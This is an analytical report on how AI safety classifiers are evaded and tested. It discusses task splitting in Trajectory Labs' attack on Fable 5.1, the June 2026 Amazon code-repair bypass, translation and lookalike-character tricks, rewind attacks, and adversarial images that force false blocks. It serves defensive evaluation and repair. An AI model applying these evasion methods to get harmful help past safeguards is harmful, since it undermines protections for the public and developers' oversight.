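In the pathogen scenarios, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Sonnet 5 gave a detailed answer to any of the 80 requests, however they were framed. Both models did worse in areas that developers have treated as less urgent, such as misuse of human tissue samples. Four scenarios are only weak evidence about pathogen requests in general, but the result suggests that good framing doesn't defeat safeguards in every area.

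Lying about the purpose of a request doesn't change what a useful answer has to contain, so an exchange classifier, which reads the answer too, can still recognise the harm. The user's earlier requests may also provide evidence, since few honest people ask for the same thing as a student, then as a historian and then as a clinician within an afternoon. A service that keeps recent requests can look for this pattern by comparing their content and ignoring the stated reasons.

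### Languages, characters and notations

A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects and has learned from less text, so it performs poorly in some languages that the main model handles well. The larger HaloGuard, for example, missed 12% of harmful requests in the Southeast Asian language group, compared with 0.3% in English. Lowering the threshold for those languages would raise an already high false positive rate.

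Translating a request need not make the main model less useful to an attacker. When Quan and colleagues translated their toxin requests into Chinese, the share of answers containing a predicted toxin rose from 50.7% to 55.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.4% to 33.0% for DeepSeek-V3. It fell from 6.3% to zero for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The increases show that the two more capable models produced predicted toxins at least as often after translation, but not that Chinese is more dangerous than English, because the translations may have changed the requests slightly.

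A service could send a request to a stronger classifier when the first one labels it differently from its English translation. Such a mismatch is a better sign of bad intentions than the use of Thai or Hindi, which does not itself suggest them. However, translating every request would add cost and delay, and a translation model may refuse to translate the harmful ones.

Users can also evade a classifier with software that replaces letters with lookalikes. This changes the tokens the classifier receives, even if a person would read the same word. A large model may still work out the meaning when a small classifier can't. Services can convert text to standard characters before classifying it, as Zhu and colleagues' grader does with answers before searching them for technical details. Lookalikes are also easy to spot, since ordinary prose rarely mixes alphabets within a word. But mathematics,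 chemistry and text copied from badly scanned documents also contain strange characters, so a service should treat them as a reason to look closer, not to refuse.

Technical notation is harder to handle because it may be impossible to convert to ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Whether the string describes a toxin depends on chemistry that isn't apparent from the letters. Quan and colleagues asked five language models whether Gemini 3 Flash's 631 answers to the toxin requests were genuine threats. Specialist software had marked 320 of the answers as plausible toxins, but four of the five models identified at most four of those 320.

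The fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged 56 of the answers that the software had marked, but also 49 that it had not. Only 53% of its flags were right, compared with 51% expected from flagging answers at random. These models were judging answers, but a request classifier would face the same problem if a user pasted in a sequence and asked for changes to it.

Sequences are at least easy to find. Quan and colleagues' software looks for the longest unbroken run of amino-acid letters, and a service could send anything it finds this way to specialist tools. One tool isn't enough, because the toxicity predictor they used also labelled about 57% of random sequences as toxic. Checking whether each sequence resembled a real, foldable protein removed all of these false alarms. Quan and colleagues consider this check too expensive to run on live traffic, but a service would need it only for the small share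 of requests and answers that contain sequences.

### Harmful conversations and a classifier without memory

A classifier that judges each message alone can miss a purpose that emerges over several messages. Quan and colleagues tested BioSafe-Guard on 90 harmful conversations of four turns each. It had no memory, so it classified every user message as if it were the first. The table shows the share of conversations in which it had flagged at least one message by each turn:

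| How the conversation develops | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user reveals the aim gradually | 73.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| The user first sets up a persona | 3.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The user first builds up a context | 76.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| All 90 conversations | 51.1% | 92.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The low figure for personas at the first turn is a minor failure at most, because those conversations opened with harmless scene-setting. The classifier flagged nearly all of them once the user began asking about the toxin. It missed only two of the 90 conversations completely.

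This is a good result, but it depends on each conversation containing at least one message that looked suspicious on its own. The conversations also followed a course fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can change course after a block. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could get through by keeping every message below the threshold, and they leave monitoring of whole conversations to future work.

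Each extra message also adds a chance of a false alarm, as each window of a long document does. The multi-turn test didn't include harmless conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would interrupt real users.

A classifier that receives the whole conversation can connect the messages. If it still misses the attack, the conversation remains in the service's records, where a slower model can examine it later.

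### Trajectory Labs' 74 hours against Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs' work for Anthropic is the most detailed public example of splitting a task until each part is harmless. Its testers spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability inside an isolated test system. They found no universal jailbreak, and they never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

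They did report 11 candidate breaks, spread over four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and sorted them as follows:

| What happened | Candidate breaks |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 found and repaired the vulnerability, which the policy allows | 1 |
| The testers split the task into allowed requests but got no working exploit | 6 |
| The testers split the task, and a weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's material | 3 |
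| The testers split the task, Fable 5.1 wrote and combined some of the parts, and a weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack | 1 |

In the ten sessions with split tasks, the testers asked for help that programmers request every day, such as repairs and tests to verify them, worked examples of documented features, explanations of a type of flaw, and small utilities. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective in these sessions. The safeguards blocked requests that did state the objective.

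The last row of the table concerns Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used software. Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations, each as an ordinary programming job, and at the testers' request ran a script that combined them. To recognise the script's purpose, a classifier would have needed information about what the components did together, and even then the part that aimed the attack came from another model.

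Anthropic has reasons to consider these results mild. It rates an evasion by how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Each of the four successes worked on only one task and took extensive manual trial and error. Anthropic also expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If correct, this prediction would be a strong argument, and running the weaker models alone on the same four tasks would test it.

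The tasks were also easier than many real attacks would be, because the testers could use public descriptions of the vulnerabilities to work out which parts to ask for. Someone looking for an unknown flaw couldn't divide the work so neatly. On the other hand, 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person, and a determined group could spend far longer. Anthropic has also since replaced the model they tested, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

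*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had earlier found a way to prompt the original Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, so Anthropic suspended the model in June. Anthropic said this technique hadn't exposed any capability unique to its strongest models either. However, the Amazon researchers got their exploit from Fable 5 itself, while Trajectory Labs always needed a second model for the decisive step.

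### Why judging requests singly is not enough

Anthropic's policy allowed each of Trajectory Labs' split requests individually, so passing them was not a classification error in the usual sense. A classifier with perfect recall and no false alarms would have passed them all, because the harm came from combining them.

Suppose that an attack needs five pieces of code and that 1 user in 100,000 is planning it. Suppose also that a harmless programmer has a 5% chance of asking for any given piece. Each piece that a user requests then multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1/0.05, or 20:

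| Pieces requested by the same user | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 97% |

A classifier that considers one piece at a time only ever has the evidence in the first row, so it would have to block about 5,000 people to stop one attacker. A system that adds up the evidence across pieces could act at the fourth or fifth piece and affect almost nobody else.

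In real traffic, harmless requests also come in groups. Someone who maintains a piece of software may need several of the same parts in one week. If a harmless programmer who asks for one part has a 50% chance of asking for each of the others, the probability that someone who asks for all five is malicious is only about 0.3%. Evaluating requests together therefore helps most when the combination is rare in legitimate work, and a defender has to study ordinary users to find out which combinations are rare.

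The service must also link the separate requests to each other. It can usually do this across conversations on one account, but it is much harder across several accounts. If an attacker takes the last step on another company's model or on their own computer, no company has the whole sequence, and better classification can't solve that.

The testers' sessions still left traces. The testers sent about 88 requests an hour on average, but an automated programming tool can easily send as many for a legitimate customer. The blocked requests are more revealing, because if an account names a target, gets blocked, and then asks a series of ordinary questions about the same software, a reviewer who sees the block has a reason to read those requests together. An attacker who never states the objective wouldn't leave this trace.

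### Files and retrieved text that the classifier does not read

A classifier can't detect harm in content it doesn't receive. Content can go unchecked when a service checks only the typed message, when a text classifier doesn't process an attached image, or when the main model fetches a web page after the check has finished. Long inputs can cause the same problem. Quan and colleagues set BioSafe-Guard to a maximum of 512 tokens, which is enough for a request of a few paragraphs. If a service cut off everything beyond that limit, the classifier would receive only about 5% of a 10,000-token document and would miss any harmful content in the rest.

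When the document is divided into windows, the classifier reads all of it but judges each window separately. A question whose parts lie in different windows can therefore escape detection, as can a task split over several conversations. The reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers exploited a similar weakness by breaking a question into scattered fragments.

A service can detect this weakness without catching an attacker by recording, for each request, the difference between the number of tokens the main model received and the number the classifier read. If the main model regularly receives more, some of its input is going unchecked. The service should also run the classifier again whenever a tool brings in new text, because the verdict on the user's first message doesn't cover a page retrieved later.

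### Forced false alarms

The reverse attack makes a classifier flag something harmless. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, describes how an attacker could alter ordinary photographs so that a classifier flags them, then post them online. When people later upload the photographs to an AI service, for example to edit or describe them, the service blocks their requests. A competitor might do this to make a service look unreliable, and an operator who gets enough complaints might turn the classifier off.

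The attack works because a guard model turns each picture into a list of numbers and classifies the picture from those numbers. Small changes to many pixels can move the numbers close to those of violent or sexual images while the picture still looks like a street or a pet to a person. The study altered 100 photographs from each of two public collections, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. It then paired the altered photographs with realistic user requests that were not used to prepare the changes.

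The four guard models flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures, but between about 76% and 86% of the altered ones. The attacker could also choose which violation the guard model reported. Llama Guard's image version, for example, labelled harmless pictures as violent crime in about 81% of cases. Such a label could be worse for the user than a refusal if the service suspends accounts for serious violations. The study describes the changes as imperceptible, but its measure of visible distortion was about 50% higher than with changes half as large, so an attentive user might notice something odd in some pictures.

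The threat is narrower than these rates suggest, because the attacker needs the guard model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of the four models in the study, but large companies keep their own classifiers' weights private. Pictures prepared for one model fooled the others in fewer than 4% of cases, so a second guard model with a different image encoder would contradict nearly all of these false alarms. However, requiring both models to agree before blocking would reduce recall somewhat, and an attacker with both sets of weights might be able to fool both with one picture.

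Simple image processing helps less. With smaller pixel changes, the attack on Llama Guard succeeded in 78.4% of cases. Compressing the picture reduced the success rate to 71.2%, blurring reduced it to 67.0%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. An attacker who expected the processing could probably prepare for it and succeed more often.

The same idea may work with text. Anthropic's classifiers review search results and attached files, so an attacker could place alarming passages in a web page to get its readers' requests blocked. The attacker would not need access to the classifier's weights, since classifiers often react to alarming phrases. In both cases, the best sign of the attack is that the same picture or page causes blocks for many unrelated users. A service that records which part of an input triggered each flag can find such a file quickly, then check it by reclassifying the users'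 requests without it.

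## Testing and repairing a classifier against evasion

The simplest way to measure how often requests evade a classifier is to collect attacks that worked in the past and count how many still get through. This test usually makes a classifier look stronger than it is, because a real attacker who gets blocked tries something else.

### Why known attacks overstate robustness

A fixed list of test attacks contains only attacks that worked against some earlier system, and developers have often trained their classifier on the same attacks or similar ones. If the classifier blocks them, the training worked, but an attack designed for this particular classifier may still succeed.

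*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But when attackers adapted their methods to each defence and spent considerable resources, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The gap is large even when the attacker has few attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested several defences on 300 harmful requests. The defences looked roughly three times as protective against fixed prompts as they did against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts. They still helped, and one that checked both requests and answers cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by 29.3 percentage points. The defences also ranked in the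 same order in both tests, so the fixed prompts correctly showed which ones were better.

A fixed list is therefore still worth keeping, because a developer can run it after every change to check that old attacks haven't started working again.

### Designing a test with an attacker who adapts

The tester has to decide what the attacker is trying to achieve, how many attempts to allow, what the attacker learns from each one, and what counts as success.

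Testers should try to complete a whole task, such as producing a working exploit for a particular flaw. A test that only counts forbidden requests that get through will miss attackers who split a task into permitted requests, as Trajectory Labs did.

The attacker's budget matters because a success rate after ten attempts can hide large differences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a defamatory article when first asked and another that gives in on the tenth attempt. Attacks on both models have a 100% success rate within ten attempts, so the paper tracks how the success rate grows with the computation an attacker uses. For attacks on a commercial service, counting blocked messages and accounts may be more useful, since blocks probably limit an attacker more than computing power does.

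A test also needs more than one kind of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within ten attempts:

| Attack | Original model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request after each failure | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made disguises, chosen at random | 86% | 83% |
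| A program searches for characters to add, using the model's weights | 36% | 67% |

Someone who used only the first attack would conclude that the training helped, and someone who used only the last would conclude that it did harm. The models tested were main models without a classifier, but a classifier could have the same uneven weaknesses.

An attacker used to test a classifier needs enough feedback to improve its attempts. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from prompt injection, describes an automated attack that failed because the attacking program had no signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The researchers rightly did not count this failure as evidence that their defence was robust. It is safer to give a test attacker more feedback than real users get, since real attackers may find other sources of information.

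People can disagree about what counts as a successful bypass. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Anthropic also pointed out that talking the main model out of a refusal doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

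To avoid such disputes, testers should define success before they start and record which model wrote each answer. This is especially important when a service sends flagged requests to a weaker model, because an answer from that model doesn't mean the classifier failed.

### Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic uses a test called rewind-attacker, in which a language model without safeguards takes the role of a human tester. The attacking model can call the protected model up to 400 times per session and is told when a classifier has blocked a request. It can then rewind the conversation to before the block and try a different approach.

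Each task runs in an isolated computer environment and has a goal that a program can verify, such as encrypting a victim's files so that only the attacker can unlock them. Other tasks involve stealing data, exploiting known vulnerabilities, controlling compromised machines and writing programs that copy themselves. Another model checks whether the attacker cheated, for example by fooling the program that verifies the goal. Anthropic ran the evaluation eight times for each model.

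The attacker succeeded about 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, so the newer safeguards were about as robust as the old ones, and they blocked harmless work less often.

The absolute rate is harder to interpret. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated attackers. If those attackers resemble the one in the test, the classifiers may do better here than against people who use different methods. But the tasks may also be easier than real attacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described its test tasks as "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage", according to SC Media. It had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

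### What outside testers found

Two other companies tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some written by people and some generated automatically, and got nothing it could have turned into a weapon.

Gray Swan ran two tests with Shade, an automated attacker it trains on a range of attack strategies, including some people have used in practice. In the first, Shade tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It succeeded with two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In the second, Shade gave 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability, to Fable 5.1. The model identified vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic's policy permits, but it did not produce a working exploit.

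Two successes in 200 questions is a low rate, but the sample is small. By the same statistical rule as for misses on a test set, the true rate could be as high as about 3% for harmful questions like these and 6% for dual-use ones. The rates also count questions rather than messages, so a question counts as a success for the attacker if any message gets an answer, even if the classifier blocked nearly all the others.

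### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has a chance p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the classifier, the probability that at least one of 400 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the service closes the account after five attempts, the probability falls to 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. A modest limit on attempts can therefore protect a service more than a large improvement in the classifier. To keep the risk at 2.5% over 400 attempts, the classifier would have to let through only about 1 attempt in 16,000 instead of 1 in 200.

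Rewinding matters for the same reason. Suppose an attack needs 19 harmless messages to set up a final message that has a 0.5% chance of getting through. An attacker who has to start again after every block can try the final message only 20 times in 400 calls, and has about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can rewind to just before the final message sets up once and can try it 381 times, which raises the chance to about 85%.

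Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the formula wrong in either direction. Some goals may be impossible to reach however often the attacker tries, because the classifier recognises every version of the request. An attacker may also learn from each block. The table compares three invented cases in which the average chance on the first attempt is always 0.5%:

| | Success within 5 attempts | Within 40 | Within 400 |
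|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 0.5% chance | 2.5% | 18% | 87% |
| One goal in ten has a 5% chance per attempt, the others none | 2.3% | 9% | 10% |
| The chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure | 3.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |

The three cases hardly differ after five attempts but differ enormously after 400, so a five-attempt test cannot distinguish them. Goals do appear to vary in difficulty, since Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a model's safeguards differed by a factor of up to about five between categories of harm. A tester should therefore run long sessions on many separate goals and report how success grows with more attempts in each category.

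By the same formula, 10a Labs' result of no successes in 6,700 prompts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 0.045% per prompt, if the prompts were independent. At that rate, someone with 400 attempts would have a 16% chance of success.

Limiting attempts works only if the attacker can't easily open another account. With five attempts per account and a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker needs 28 accounts for an even chance of succeeding at least once and 80 for an 87% chance. If each account costs $20, 28 accounts cost $560, which wouldn't stop a serious criminal. Requiring a phone number or payment card raises the price, and so does linking accounts that share a card or send nearly identical requests. Attackers can get around both with stolen accounts.

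The limit can also shut out harmless users. A programmer whose tools send 1,000 requests a week would be blocked about ten times a week if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them. The service could count only blocks that a slower, more accurate classifier confirms, or only those for clearly prohibited work such as ransomware. Even then, a person should probably review an account before the service closes it.

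### The June 2026 bypass

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak it over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found another way past the cybersecurity safeguards.

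Willison (2026) quotes an account of the method by Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who heads Luta Security. The Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several steps, some of them manual, to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

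The researchers got some of what the classifier was meant to withhold by asking the model to fix flaws in code, a request programmers make every day. This worked because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a test of the repair can also show how to exploit the unrepaired program.

On Friday 12 June, at about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

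In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that Fable 5's supposed safeguards against creating cyberattacks were "bypassed within days". Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing dangerous. It found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Moussouris agreed that the method was easy but argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it (Kahn, 2026).

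These positions are compatible. The classifier failed to block something it was meant to block, and the researchers gained little they couldn't have got elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show whether the same method would have worked on flaws that only Anthropic's strongest models can find. Testing the method on flaws that are harder to find, with weaker models as a comparison, would have been more informative.

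Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

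A 99% block rate offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. The rate was also measured on a method that Anthropic already knew about, so it is poor evidence of how often a new method would be blocked.

The extra false alarms in routine coding were hard to avoid because the attack was a request to fix code. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the added false alarms.

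By September, Fable 5.1 let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so users could directly request much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a workaround in June.

### Scoring how serious an evasion is

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common way to measure a jailbreak's severity. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

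The scale adds up a jailbreak's scores on four questions: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks or targets it works on, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. If the first score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

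Anthropic illustrates the first question with the Log4Shell vulnerability. If a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have helped attackers greatly. If a model found it today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The June bypass can be scored in the same way from the published evidence:

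| Question | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Zero, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Number of targets | More than one, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Moderate, since the request was simple but the researchers had to do some work by hand |
| Ease of discovery | High, since it was an ordinary programming request |
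| **Level** | **CJS-0, because the gain is zero** |

The result depends entirely on the first answer. If the method had also revealed flaws that no weaker model could find, the gain would have been above zero and the high score for discovery would have counted. A jailbreak should therefore score zero only after somebody has tried it on difficult targets.

The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the capabilities attackers already have, which is the right measure for deciding how urgently to respond. But a jailbreak's severity rating can then fall because a competitor releases a strong model with weak safeguards. If every developer measures its failures against the others' models, each can call its own failures minor while the capabilities available to attackers keep growing.

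### Standard characters and agreement between wordings

Once testers have found an evasion, the easiest repairs change the classifier's input. Shao and colleagues tested ChemGuard-MS, their system for screening chemistry requests, with full-width letters and with invisible characters inserted into the text. Their software converts both to ordinary text before classification, so the classifier receives the same input as it would for the plain request, and these two disguises can't change its output.

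This repair covers only the characters on the developer's list and does nothing about translations, code words or text inside images. Conversion can also damage harmless text (one common standard turns 10² into 102), so the service should send the main model the original text.

ChemGuard-MS also considers each request in a plain and an academic wording, and allows it without checking the compound only if both look harmless. Let A be the event that the classifier wrongly clears the plain wording of a harmful request, and B the event that it wrongly clears the academic wording. The request gets through this check only if A and B both happen. Since every case in which both happen is also a case of A, the probability of both cannot exceed P(A). The same is true of P(B), so

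P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Suppose a classifier checks a plain and an academic wording of each request, and the request gets through only if both are cleared. If the classifier wrongly clears 6% of the plain wordings of harmful requests and 10% of the academic ones, at most 6% of harmful requests get through, or 0.6% if the errors are independent. Requiring both checks to agree therefore never misses more harmful requests than the better check alone, but it may not miss fewer.

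Similar checks tend to fail together. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* compared two defences that both instruct the main model how to treat a prompt. Of the harmful requests that got past one, 73% also got past the other. With the same overlap, about 4.4% of harmful requests in the example above would get through, much closer to the limit of 6% than to 0.6%.

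Requiring agreement also produces more false alarms. If the classifier flags 2% of harmless requests in the plain wording and 3% in the academic one, it will flag between 3% and 5% in at least one of them. ChemGuard-MS holds some of these conflicts for human review, which a chat service could rarely do. A live service would also need a model to write the second wording, and the rewrite could leave out the detail that made the request harmful.

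An attacker can still search for a request that passes in both wordings. The bound holds during such a search, but P(A) and P(B) are much higher than on ordinary test requests.

### Whole conversations and accounts

If a user evades the classifier by spreading a request's purpose over several messages, the classifier needs to read the whole conversation each time a new message arrives. In a conversation of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, rereading everything means processing 410,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if each message is read once. Storing the classifier's earlier calculations avoids most of the extra work.

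The classifier must also be trained on long conversations, because one trained mostly on single questions could be given all 40 messages and still fail to connect them. Anthropic weighted the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers towards long tasks carried out by AI agents, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

Attackers can respond by spreading the work over several conversations. Monitoring each account can catch this, but not if the attacker also uses several accounts or another company's model.

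### Retraining on successful attacks

Developers can add successful attacks to the classifier's training data. Anthropic starts with harmful exchanges, rewrites them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then repeatedly adds attacks that its automated attackers find. It also invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a bug-reporting service.

Retraining works best against attacks similar to those the developer already has. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that such training remained brittle when the examples left out some attack strategies. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

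A developer can check for this problem by keeping whole attack strategies out of the training data. Suppose testers have found attacks that use false purposes, translations and split tasks. If the developer trains the classifier on the first two and tests it on split tasks, the result shows how well it handles a strategy it hasn't trained on. Training on some examples of all three and testing on the rest mainly shows whether the classifier recognises variations of familiar attacks.

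The developer then has to run the adaptive test again, since the attacker may find a way around the repair. The developer also has to test harmless requests that resemble the attack. After the June repair, for example, these would have been ordinary requests to fix bugs in code with and without security flaws.

### Limiting what attackers learn

Attackers improve faster when they get detailed feedback. Suppose a service blocks requests that score above 0.5, and a rewording lowers a harmful request's score from 0.95 to 0.80. The attacker learns that the change helped if the service displays the score, but not if it only announces that the request was blocked. A service should therefore hide scores and any reasoning by the classifier from users.

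Hiding the block itself would give attackers even less information, but users objected strongly when Anthropic hid its limits on AI development. In practice, services have to tell everyone when they block a request, so attackers learn at least whether each attempt was blocked.

Withholding feedback also doesn't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. Anyone can download an open guard model and test requests on their own computer, where they can see all its scores without putting an account at risk. Attacks developed this way don't always carry over to other models. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on one open model succeeded on another for 15% of the harmful requests. An operator who relies on an open guard model should assume that attackers can practise on the same model.
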